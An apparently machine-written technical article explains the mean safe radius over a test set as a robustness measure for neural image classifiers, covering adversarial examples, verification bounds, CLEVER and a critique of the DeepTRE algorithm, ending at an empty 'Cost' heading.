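# The mean safe radius over a test set as a measure of neural network robustness

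## What the estimate is and where it came from

The mean safe radius summarises how much a neural network's inputs can change before its answers change. An evaluator finds, for each input in a test set, the largest size of change that cannot alter the network's answer, and averages these sizes. Researchers have computed averages of this kind since the first work on adversarial examples in 2013, under several names and mostly for networks that classify images.

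### Classifiers, adversarial examples and distances

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a confidence value for every label and selecting the label with the highest value. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten labels. Much of the research on robustness uses MNIST, a public collection of greyscale digit images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

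Such networks can be very accurate and still fail on altered images that look unchanged to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they tried, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise heavy enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left about half of them with the right label, while distortions found by the search, at roughly a sixteenth of that size, produced a wrong label every time.

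To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use:

- The L0 distance, also called the Hamming distance, counts the pixels that differ.
- The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

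If one pixel in a four-pixel image darkens by 0.3 and another brightens by 0.4, the L0 distance between the old and new images, which counts the changed pixels, is 2. The L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any pixel, is 0.4. If all four pixels change by 0.25 instead, the L0 distance is 4, the L2 distance is still 0.5, and the L∞ distance is 0.25. A perturbation size therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance was used, and averages in different distances are not comparable. On MNIST, for example, the L∞ distance cannot exceed 1, while the L0 distance can reach 784. Carlini and Wagner add that no distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

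### From one radius to an average

The safe radius r(x) of an input x is the largest d such that the classifier gives every valid input at distance d or less from x the same label as x. A perturbed image is valid only if its brightness values are still between 0 and 1.

For L2 and L∞, the safe radius is in effect the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Strictly, it is the least upper bound of the safe radii, because if that example lies at exactly 0.8, every radius below 0.8 is safe but 0.8 itself is not. When distance is the number of pixels changed, the safe radius is one less than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For example, if changing three pixels can flip the label but changing two cannot, the safe radius is 2 and the nearest adversarial example is at distance 3.

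The definition uses the classifier's own decision and ignores the true label, so a misclassified image also has a safe radius, within which the classifier keeps giving the same wrong answer. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. Such a classifier is useless but perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its answer.

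The mean safe radius of a test set is the sum of its inputs' safe radii divided by the number of inputs. Often nobody knows the exact radii, so the evaluator has to average bounds instead. The table shows an invented test set of five images under the L2 distance.

| Test image | Safe radius | Proven lower bound | Upper bound from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
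| 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The radii add up to 5.0, so the mean is 1.0. An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.9 from image 2, that image's safe radius is at most 0.9. A proof that no adversarial example exists within 0.6 of the image shows that its safe radius is at least 0.6. An evaluator who had only the two columns of bounds could conclude that the mean lies between 0.8 and 1.2. With the attack alone, the evaluator would report 1.2 and would know only that the true mean is no higher.

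A different five images would give a different mean. An evaluator usually wants the population mean, E[r(X)], which is the expected safe radius of an input X drawn at random from the input distribution, the probability distribution of the inputs the classifier will receive in use. The population mean is a fixed property of the classifier, the input distribution and the chosen distance. The mean safe radius over the test set estimates it, just as the average height in a survey estimates the average height in a country.

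### Three claims that one number can suggest

Someone who reads that a classifier has a mean safe radius of 1.0 may take this in any of three ways:

1. These test images have an average safe radius of 1.0.
2. Images from the input distribution have an average safe radius of about 1.0.
3. The classifier is safe on every image.

To establish a claim about the test images alone, an evaluator needs the exact safe radius of each image, or proven lower and upper bounds on it, and can then do the arithmetic. How the evaluator picked the images doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

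To make a claim about the input distribution, the evaluator needs a way to connect the tested images to the untested ones, and random sampling can provide it. If the evaluator drew enough images independently from the distribution, statistical theory can put a margin of error around the mean. This gives a statistical guarantee, which is a bound that holds with a stated confidence if the sampling was as assumed. The word "about" in the second claim refers to that margin.

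A claim that a network is safe on every image must specify a perturbation size and a set of inputs. It also needs yet another kind of evidence, a formal proof that covers every input in that set, including untested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that one of the main drawbacks of checking robustness point by point is that the results do not necessarily carry over to unchecked points. They see testing points drawn from a distribution thought to represent the input space as a partial remedy.

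### The origin of the average

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced adversarial examples, reported an "average minimum distortion" for each of six MNIST classifiers, ranging from 0.058 to 0.14. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, converts this to L2 distance, giving a range of about 1.6 to 3.9. They averaged over training images, and because their search found only approximately minimal changes, the figures are averages of upper bounds on the minimum distortion. A linear classifier that mislabelled a fifth of the test images had the highest average, while the lowest was for a network with a test error of 1.64%.

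Fawzi and colleagues defined a classifier's robustness as the expected size of the smallest label-changing perturbation for an input drawn from the data distribution, which is the population mean. They noted that this differs slightly from the earlier average by Szegedy and colleagues, which measured the change needed to make the label wrong rather than just different. They also contrasted their average distance to the decision boundary with the margin of a support vector machine (an older type of classifier), which is conventionally the minimum distance over the training points.

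One of their examples shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the population mean. The task is to tell images with one vertical line from images with one horizontal line. Every pixel of a vertical-line image is brighter by a tiny amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a. A linear classifier that only adds up the pixels' brightness makes no mistakes, yet an image with d pixels is only √d·a from the decision boundary. For images of 25 pixels and a = 0.001, the population mean is 0.005, and a smaller a would reduce it further without lowering the accuracy from 100%.

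The version most widely used in early evaluations divides the size of each perturbation by the size of its image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defined robustness as the expected value of r(x)/‖x‖₂, where ‖x‖₂ is the image's L2 distance from an all-zero image, and estimated it by averaging this ratio over a test set. A value of 0.2 means that the perturbation is on average a fifth as large as the image.

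Dividing each safe radius by the size of its image makes the average independent of the brightness scale, but it also changes what the average measures and can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. For example, on two images of size 10 and 5, classifier A has safe radii of 1.0 and 0.5, a mean of 0.75, and classifier B has radii of 0.4 and 1.0, a mean of 0.70. After division, A has ratios of 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.10, and B has ratios of 0.04 and 0.2, which average 0.12.

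In the DeepFool experiments, the estimate also depended strongly on the attack. For one MNIST network, the normalised mean was 0.20 with DeepFool, 0.25 with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 with the fast gradient sign method, a faster and cruder attack. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the safe radius, so the lowest figure is the closest to the true mean. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the CaffeNet network appeared more robust than GoogLeNet under DeepFool (0.0027 against 0.0019) but less robust under the fast gradient sign method (0.035 against 0.047). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believe that DeepFool's perturbations are good approximations of the smallest ones, but do not claim that they are the smallest.

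In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) called the radius of a single input its "pointwise robustness", defined as the smallest L∞ perturbation size at which the label can change. They distinguished the quantity defined over the input distribution from its estimate, which assumes independent samples and for which they used the test set in practice. They argued that only adversarial examples closer than some threshold matter, so they summarised how often these occur and how close they lie, rather than taking a plain mean over all inputs. In *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) derived sizes below which a perturbation cannot change the label.

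*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, by Ruan, Wu and colleagues, introduced the definition at the centre of later discussion. The preprint appeared in April 2018, and a revised version followed in 2019. They define the "maximum safe radius" of an input and then "global robustness" as the expected maximum safe radius over a test set, which they present as a natural extension of the concept in Peck and colleagues' paper. They use the L0 distance, which they consider a good stand-in for physical attacks such as a sticker on a street sign, and their algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the average. For a small MNIST network with input images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the final value was 2.1 pixels, over a sample of 5,300 images.

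The "expectation" in this definition is the sum over the finite test set divided by the number of inputs. Ruan and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent draws from a distribution, but only an inference to the population mean needs this assumption. The 2019 text also puts a one-pixel gap between a safe radius and the nearest adversarial example, a gap that is large when the average is about two pixels. An input whose label flips after t changes has a safe radius of t − 1, but the optimisation problem that defines the overall score averages the distances t. The 2018 preprint by Ruan and colleagues excludes the outer edge from the safe region, so its safe radius is also t.

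### Two meanings of "global robustness"

Ruan and colleagues adopted the term "global robustness" after Katz and colleagues had used it in a different sense, for a property of all pairs of nearby inputs in a whole region. Later works such as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) also apply it, with differing definitions, to every possible input. In this sense, a network either has or lacks global robustness at a given perturbation size, whereas Ruan and colleagues use the term for an average, which every classifier has.

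The literature has not settled whether the mean safe radius over a test set measures global robustness. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, say that the expected safe radius around a test set differs from the common definitions of global robustness, and leave open whether others will adopt it. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, find no agreed definition of global robustness. They cite a draft international standard in which the term covers the entire input space, but they also list the averages from DeepFool and from Ruan and colleagues, which are statistics of local radii, as global metrics.

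The wording of the 2019 paper adds to the risk of confusion. Ruan and colleagues write that their measure aims to capture the worst-case local robustness among a set of inputs, but the formula takes the mean across inputs. Each radius reflects a worst case only over perturbations of its own input. The "provable guarantees" in the title concern the bounds on that mean and their convergence to its exact value for the test set. A "global robustness of 2.1 pixels" is compatible with many images on which changing a single pixel flips the label, though a reader who takes "global" to mean all inputs could easily read it as a promise that changing two pixels never does.

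## How the safe radius of one input is found or bounded

To find an image's exact safe radius, an evaluator has to show that no smaller perturbation changes the network's classification, and there are far too many perturbations to test individually. Evaluators therefore compute the average from narrow intervals that are certain to contain each radius, proven lower bounds, or upper bounds found by attacks.

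### Verifiers and attacks

Most verifiers check a given perturbation size, usually written ε, rather than compute a radius. They try to determine whether any perturbation of an image up to that size changes its label. For a correctly classified image, the answer depends on the worst-case margin, which is the largest value that a wrong label's score minus the right label's score can reach under any permitted perturbation. If this margin is negative, the right label scores highest under every permitted perturbation, so the image is safe at ε.

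The margin is hard to compute because the network's neurons can switch between two behaviours as the input changes. Most networks in this research use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If no neuron switched under any permitted perturbation, the network would be a linear function over that range, and the worst perturbation would be easy to find. In practice some do switch, and each one can double the number of cases, so twenty give up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every instance.

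A complete verifier covers all the cases. It typically picks a neuron, treats its two states as separate branches, discards any branch in which it can prove the margin negative, and splits the remaining branches again. With unlimited time and memory, it always ends with a proof or an adversarial example.

An incomplete verifier saves time by replacing each switching neuron with a simpler approximation that includes everything the neuron can do, and usually more. This gives an upper bound on the margin. A negative upper bound proves the image safe, while a positive one is inconclusive. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) gives an example of a handwritten 8 that a network might mistake for a 2. A loose approximation gives an upper bound of 0.036, which is inconclusive. A tighter, slower one gives −0.179, which proves that the network cannot mistake the 8 for a 2.

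In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) checked 88 correctly classified MNIST digits at ε = 0.1. Their complete verifier proved 69 of them safe. An incomplete method proved only 56, so it was inconclusive on at least 13 safe digits.

Attacks give an upper bound on the safe radius, because the radius cannot exceed the distance from the input to an adversarial example, however the attacker found it. Some larger perturbations may still leave the label unchanged, although the survey by Wang and colleagues defines the upper bound as if all of them changed it. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, since a better attack might succeed at the same distance.

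### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

An evaluator can narrow down the radius by querying a complete verifier repeatedly. If an image is safe at ε, it is safe at every smaller size, and an adversarial example within ε is also within every larger size. Each query can therefore halve the range that contains the radius. Suppose the radius lies between 0 and 0.4. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.2, the evaluator tries 0.1; if the image is safe there, the next query is at 0.15. Eight queries reduce the range to 0.4/2⁸, or about 0.0016. Some verifiers can instead search for the nearest adversarial example directly, but halving works with any complete verifier.

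Verification algorithms usually assume real-number arithmetic, but computers round, which limits how exact the result can be. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that an adversarial example very close to the decision boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. For the competition, they fixed one software version and put examples whose outputs met the conditions only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the chosen software.

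### Averaging the bounds

Bounds on the individual radii carry over directly to the mean. If lᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of n inputs, where rᵢ is the safe radius, then adding up the inequalities and dividing by n gives

(1/n) Σ lᵢ ≤ (1/n) Σ rᵢ ≤ (1/n) Σ uᵢ.

The width of the resulting interval is the average of the individual gaps. In the invented example below, the evaluator treats each of three MNIST images differently and measures distances in L∞.

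| Image | Evidence | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete verifier with a search over ε | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| B | Incomplete verifier and an attack | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| C | Incomplete verifier and a weaker attack | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Mean | | 0.030 | 0.060 |

The mean safe radius of these images lies between 0.030 and 0.060. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from B and C, so further work on A would barely narrow this range. If the true radii are 0.051, 0.040 and 0.029, the mean is 0.040, and averaging only the upper bounds would overstate it by 50%.

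The mean attack distance over a set of test images is never below their true mean safe radius, because no attack distance is below the safe radius of its image. Adding more images reduces the random variation from the choice of images, but it does not remove the average amount by which the attack overestimates the radius.

If a method finds no bound for an image, the mean should still include that image, with a trivial bound in place of the missing one. If no verifier had proved anything about image C, its lower bound would be 0 and the lower mean would fall to about 0.027. If no attack on C had succeeded, the only safe upper bound would be 1, the largest possible L∞ distance on MNIST, and the upper mean would rise to 0.374. Leaving C out would instead give an upper mean of 0.061, which could be too low because C may have resisted the attack due to a large radius. If C had a radius of 0.2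 and A and B had the same radii as before, the true mean of the three would be 0.097.

One network has a provably larger mean safe radius than another on a test set only if the mean of its lower bounds exceeds the mean of the other's upper bounds.

### CLEVER, an estimate of a lower bound

In 2018, complete verification could not handle large image classifiers, and attacks gave only upper bounds on the safe radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound without using any attack and can handle networks trained on ImageNet.

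The score is based on a theorem that does give a true lower bound on the safe radius. Let g(x) be the predicted label's score minus the score of some other label. The network can switch to that other label only once g has fallen to zero. If g is 2 at the original image and never changes by more than 4 per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. The maximum rate of change is called the local Lipschitz constant, L. The safe radius is at least the smallest value of g(x)/L over all other labels. If L is the maximum only within distance R of the image, the bound cannot exceed R.

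L is the steepest slope of g anywhere in the region, which is hard to find. To estimate it, CLEVER samples batches of random points around the image, computes the slope at each point, and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to these batch maxima and uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of L.

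This replacement breaks the guarantee. If the true constant is 4 but the estimate is 2.5, the score in the example becomes 2/2.5 = 0.8, although the theorem supports only 2/4 = 0.5. An adversarial example at distance 0.6 would then lie within the supposedly safe distance of 0.8.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and adds a step that rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels. The rounding barely affects the network's behaviour, but the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the slope at randomly sampled points is almost surely zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and rates it as extremely robust.

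The theorem requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase with vertical jumps does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, so that the theorem applies. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on any of them as small as desired. Hiding useful slopes in this way is called gradient masking, and it also defeats many attacks. Goodfellow worried that users would not notice when CLEVER fails. Numerical rounding can flatten slopes in an ordinary network too, and a user who sees a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust.

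Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They intend CLEVER for designers who can see inside the network and would therefore know about the rounding step. Since rounding hardly changes the image, the designer can compute the slope as if that step were not there. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network, with two masking steps. Masking did not inflate the average score for the most likely wrong label, which was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 after a reduction in colour depth and 0.115 after JPEG compression. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the network's raw output scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing slopes.

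The reply deals with masking steps that the evaluator knows about and can work around, but it does not turn the estimate into a bound. On the unmasked network, the average attack distance was 0.206 and the CLEVER score was 0.142. This is consistent with the score being a lower bound, but the attack distance is only an upper bound on the true average, which could be below 0.142. A CLEVER score therefore belongs in neither the lower nor the upper column of the table above, and an average of CLEVER scores does not bound the mean safe radius from either side.

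### A grid search with parallel queries

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used a complete verifier to find lower and upper bounds on the safe radius for many images and networks. Their main experiment covered 12 conventionally trained, fully connected MNIST networks, with the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. They left out images that a network misclassified, which gave 2,301 pairs of network and image. They measured distance in the L∞ norm and limited each query to one hour of processor time.

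Ordinary halving wastes time when a single query is slow, because nothing else can happen until it ends. Bosman and colleagues adapted a method called k-binary search, which runs k queries at once. In the main experiment k was 2, and the search for one image went as follows:

1. The program sets up a grid of 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.
2. It starts two queries that divide the range into three roughly equal parts, at about 0.133 and 0.267.
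3. When one query finishes, its answer may settle the other. An adversarial example within 0.133 is also within 0.267, so the program stops the larger query early. Likewise, a proof of safety at 0.267 makes the query at 0.133 unnecessary.
4. If the answer does not settle the other query, that query keeps running, and the program starts a new one at the midpoint of the remaining range.
5. The search ends when the program has no useful grid values left to try. It records the largest ε at which the verifier proved the image safe.

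If the image is safe at 0.003 and has an adversarial example within 0.005, the recorded value is 0.003, while the true radius is at least 0.003 and less than 0.005. When every relevant query succeeds, rounding to the grid lowers the mean by at most 0.002. The recorded means on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068, so the reduction is at most about 7% for the least robust network and 3% for the most robust.

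The interval widens when the verifier runs out of time or memory. Suppose it proves an image safe at 0.041, times out at 0.043 and 0.045, and finds an adversarial example at 0.047. The program records 0.041, a conservative lower bound, but the true radius could be anything from there to just under 0.047. Bosman and colleagues call an unresolved query between these two values a critical termination, and they call the distance between the values the verification gap.

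In the main experiment they counted 61 critical terminations, or 2.6% of the 2,301 pairs of network and image. They mistakenly describe this as a share of all queries, although each pair took about a dozen queries.

### What the search costs

The main experiment took 8,132 hours of processor time, or about 3.5 hours for each pair of image and network, even though the images and networks were small. Two queries ran at a time, so the elapsed time was 4,283 hours.

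Running queries in parallel can shorten the wait for each image but uses more processor time. On the training images, going from one query at a time to two cut the average wait per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds and raised processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. Running eight at a time cut the wait to 4,433 seconds but used more than twice as much processor time as running two. The wait grew again with sixteen, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query getting a smaller share of memory. The recorded lower bounds were the same in every case.

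The rate of critical terminations was not as low for other networks. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, tends to make networks more robust but also harder to verify. Bosman and colleagues adversarially retrained two of the MNIST networks, using two methods for each. They also tested networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and for German traffic signs. For these two datasets they used a faster verifier, α,β-CROWN, on graphics processors. They ran one query at a time, with a limit of one hour per query and ε in steps of 1/255.

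The table gives their results on test images for fully connected networks. An image is unsolved if no query about it returned an answer. The two adversarial methods are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

| Network | Training | Critical terminations | Unsolved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, least robust of the 12 | Conventional | 5% | 0% |
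| | FGSM | 31% | 0% |
| | PGD | 35% | 0% |
| MNIST, most robust of the 12 | Conventional | 19% | 0% |
| | FGSM | 36% | 0% |
| | PGD | 31% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 44% | 30% |
| | FGSM | 31% | 51% |
| | PGD | 30% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, critical terminations became rarer after adversarial training only because many more images had no result. Bosman and colleagues considered these results too poor to analyse further. They did not replace the difficult images, since that would have biased the results towards images that are easy to verify.

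Large gaps between the lower and upper bounds can make a comparison of means inconclusive. For one convolutional MNIST network with conventional training, the lower bounds averaged 0.127 and the verification gap averaged 0.016, so the mean safe radius was between about 0.127 and 0.143. After adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.1, the range was 0.133 to 0.186. The average lower bound is slightly higher, but the ranges overlap, so either network could have the larger mean safe radius. Training with perturbations of up to 0.3 gave a range of 0.288 to 0.324, a clear gain over both.

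### How far verification reaches now

Verifiers keep improving, but the annual competition limits how long they can run. In 2026 the time limits for a set of related queries could total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 queries. α,β-CROWN came first among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list. Finding a radius takes several such queries, because each one tests a single ε.

Verifying images together can save time. BaVerLy, the complete verifier by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, forms small batches of images that have the same label and activate similar neurons. It analyses each image separately through the early layers and then treats the batch as one problem. A successful proof covers every image in the batch. If the proof fails, BaVerLy picks out one suspect image, checks it alone, and continues with the rest.

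This was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking images one by one, and 4.1 times as fast at best. For 100 MNIST images and a convolutional network of 5,704 ReLU neurons, the time at ε = 0.03 fell from 32 hours to 12. If each value of ε took 12 hours, the eight steps of a binary search down to a fine grid would take about four days.

The largest network in the study had 7,144 ReLU neurons and classified 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ε in that test was 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest brightness change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

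Another approach is to run a fast verifier first, then a slower one only on the images the first fails to certify. A proof from either is enough, so the combination certifies at least as many images as either verifier alone. If the fast verifier takes time T₁ per image and certifies m of n images, and the slower one takes T₂ per image, the total time is n·T₁ + (n − m)·T₂.

Maleki and colleagues tested a cascade of two incomplete verifiers on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at ε = 0.1. On one network, the faster verifier certified 42% of the images, and the slower one certified 88% at an average of 329 minutes per image. The cascade ran the slower verifier only on the 58% that the faster one had not certified, which cut the average to 191 minutes and still certified 88%. Shortcuts within the slower verifier cut the average further, to 111 minutes. On a second network,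 whose training suited the faster verifier, the cascade with these shortcuts took 35 minutes, a reduction of almost 90%.

They also ran an attack, which limits how many more images any verifier could certify. On the second network, the attack succeeded on 12% of the images and the cascade certified the other 88%, so no verifier could certify more. On the first, it succeeded on 10%, leaving 2% undecided. An evaluator can bound radii in the same way, by keeping for each image the largest lower bound that any verifier proves and the smallest distance at which any attack succeeds.

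Bosman and colleagues note that the largest networks in use can have billions of parameters and that current verifiers do not scale to them. Randomized smoothing gives lower bounds on the safe radius for much larger classifiers than complete verifiers can handle, but the bounds apply to a noise-averaged version of the classifier and hold only at a stated confidence level.

When distance is the number of changed pixels, a proof is difficult because it has to cover every set of pixels that could change. An MNIST image contains about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for this setting that resolved 2,799 of 3,189 cases, with a time limit of half an hour for most networks. It resolved 99.8% of cases when three pixels could change, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five.

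## An algorithm that bounds the mean for changed pixels

Ruan and colleagues built a tool, DeepTRE, that bounds the mean safe radius over a test set when distance is the number of changed pixels. It searches all single pixels, then all pairs, then all sets of three, and gives a lower and an upper bound after every round. Each round covers every set of pixels but only samples the brightness values those pixels can take, which limits what the search can prove.

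### One problem that splits into many

Ruan and colleagues write the average as a single optimisation problem. Given test images x₁, …, x_N, the task is to choose an altered version x′ᵢ of each image so that every label changes and the average number of changed pixels is as small as possible:

minimise (1/N) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖₀, subject to label(x′ᵢ) ≠ label(xᵢ) for every i.

Here ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖₀ is the number of pixels in which the two images differ. Each x′ᵢ can be chosen independently, so the sum is smallest when every term is smallest. The solution is the average of t₁, …, t_N, where tᵢ is the distance from image i to its nearest adversarial example. If four images need 1, 2, 2 and 5 changed pixels, the solution is 2.5.

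Processing the images together therefore doesn't change the answer, but it saves time. DeepTRE packs the altered versions of many images into one large array, or tensor, so that a graphics processor can run them through the network in parallel. This was 38 times as fast as using an ordinary processor on an MNIST network and 93 times as fast on a CIFAR-10 network.

### How much damage a set of pixels can do

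Suppose an attacker may change only the pixels in a chosen set, but may give them any brightness between 0 and 1. Ruan and colleagues call the images within the attacker's reach a subspace. The subspace sensitivity is the largest fall in the network's confidence in its original label:

S = c(x) − min c(x′),

where c is the confidence in the label of the unaltered image x, and the minimum is over all images x′ in the subspace. If c(x) is 0.80 and the worst brightness values for pixels 3 and 7 bring it down to 0.55, the sensitivity of that pair is 0.25. Adding another pixel to the set can only raise the sensitivity or leave it the same, because the attacker is free not to use the extra pixel.

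The program searches for the minimum by trying 1/h evenly spaced values for each pixel, where h is the grid step. A step of 0.25 gives four values for one pixel, 16 combinations for a pair and 64 for a set of three.

The true minimum may lie between grid points. Ruan and colleagues bound the resulting error with the Lipschitz constant K, the fastest rate at which the confidence can change. Any brightness value is within h/2 of a grid value, so any change to t pixels is within an L2 distance of (h/2)√t from a grid point. The true minimum is then at most K(h/2)√t below the lowest value on the grid.

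This allowance can be large. If K is 2 and h is 0.25, the allowance for a single pixel is 0.25, so a grid minimum of 0.60 guarantees a confidence of only 0.35. Reducing h to 0.05 would reduce the allowance to 0.05, but it would increase the number of combinations for a set of three pixels from 64 to 8,000.

### The bounds from each round

In round t, the program computes the sensitivity of every set of t pixels for each image and sorts the sets from most to least damaging.

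For the lower bound, the program checks the altered image with the largest fall in confidence. If that image has kept its label, the program raises the lower bound on the safe radius to t. If the label has changed, the safe radius is t − 1, since the previous round found no smaller change that altered the label. The search on the original image then ends.

To find the upper bound, the program applies the changes from the most damaging set, then adds those from the next, and continues until the label changes. The number of pixels changed is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It often includes unnecessary changes, so a tightening step looks for pixels that the program can restore without bringing back the original label. Ruan and colleagues treat this step as another minimisation problem of the same form and solve it with the same search.

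If the lower and upper bounds average l and u over the test set, the running estimate is their midpoint, (l + u)/2, with an error of at most (u − l)/2. The user can stop after any round and still have the estimate and its error bound.

### A four-pixel example

In an invented example, a network with two labels, A and B, gives a four-pixel image label A with a confidence of 0.80. The label changes if this confidence falls below 0.50. For simplicity, each pixel has one value that lowers the confidence the most, regardless of which other pixels change.

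| Changed pixels | Fall in confidence | Remaining confidence in A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.65 | A |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.68 | A |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.78 | A |
| 1 and 2 | 0.22 | 0.58 | A |
| 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | B |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.44 | B |

In the first round, pixel 1 is the most damaging. Changing it leaves the label at A, so the lower bound becomes 1. The program then adds pixel 2, which barely helps because its effect overlaps with that of pixel 1. Adding pixel 3 changes the label, so the upper bound is 3.

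Tightening restores pixel 1. The label is still B, so changing two pixels is enough to change the label, and the upper bound falls to 2. Restoring pixel 2 or 3 as well would bring back label A. The running estimate is now 1.5, with an error bound of 0.5.

In the second round, the most damaging pair is 2 and 3, and it changes the label. The program sets the safe radius to 2 − 1 = 1 and stops.

### The one-pixel gap

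The second round was unnecessary. After the first, the evaluator already knew that changing any one pixel leaves the label the same but changing some pair of pixels alters it, so the safe radius had to be 1. The bounds seemed to leave a gap only because the upper bound was on the adversarial distance, which is always one pixel larger than the safe radius. Subtracting 1 from it gives an upper bound on the safe radius, which can be compared directly with the lower bound.

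Ruan and colleagues do not do this. In a later, extended revision of the preprint, they state that the upper bounds converge to the safe radius. This is impossible under their definition, because each upper bound counts the changed pixels in an actual adversarial example.

The optimisation problem implies that the figure of 2.1 pixels reported for the small MNIST network is the average adversarial distance, which would make the mean safe radius 1.1 pixels. If 2.1 is instead the mean safe radius, the nearest adversarial examples are 3.1 pixels away on average.

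Another of their results supports the first reading. They report that for one photograph and the network AlexNet, the search converged at 2 after checking only single pixels. Checking single pixels can prove a safe radius of at most 1, so the 2 must be the distance to an adversarial example.

### Weak points in the lower bound

Ruan and colleagues aim to prove that a lower bound of t rules out every adversarial example with at most t changed pixels. If there were such an example, its changed pixels would belong to some set of t pixels, and altering the most damaging set of t pixels would lower the confidence at least as much. They conclude that the image altered in this way would also have a new label, which contradicts the program's check.

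This reasoning works with two labels, because the label changes whenever confidence in the original falls below one half, but it can fail with three or more. Suppose the confidence in the original label is 0.60. Changing pixel 1 gives the three labels confidences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the network keeps the original label. Changing pixel 2 gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so the network switches to the second label. The rule as written checks only the image with pixel 1 changed, because that change lowers the original label's confidence more. It would therefore raise the lower bound to 1, even though changing pixel 2 alone changes the label.

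The program could fix this by checking all the labels. It would not need to run the network again, because the network already computes the confidence in every label at each grid point.

The rule also ignores brightness values between grid points. To rule out adversarial examples there, the program must show that the original label leads every other label by more than a suitable Lipschitz allowance. Ruan and colleagues give a grid step of 0.25 for the small MNIST network but no Lipschitz constant, so a reader cannot calculate the allowance. Without the allowance, the lower bound could be too high even if the program checked every label on the grid.

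The upper bounds do not have these problems, since an adversarial example proves that the safe radius is at most the number of pixels changed. The argument that these bounds never rise from one round to the next is flawed, because it assumes that a larger fall in confidence means fewer changed pixels. A program can avoid the issue by keeping the smallest upper bound found so far.

### Cost

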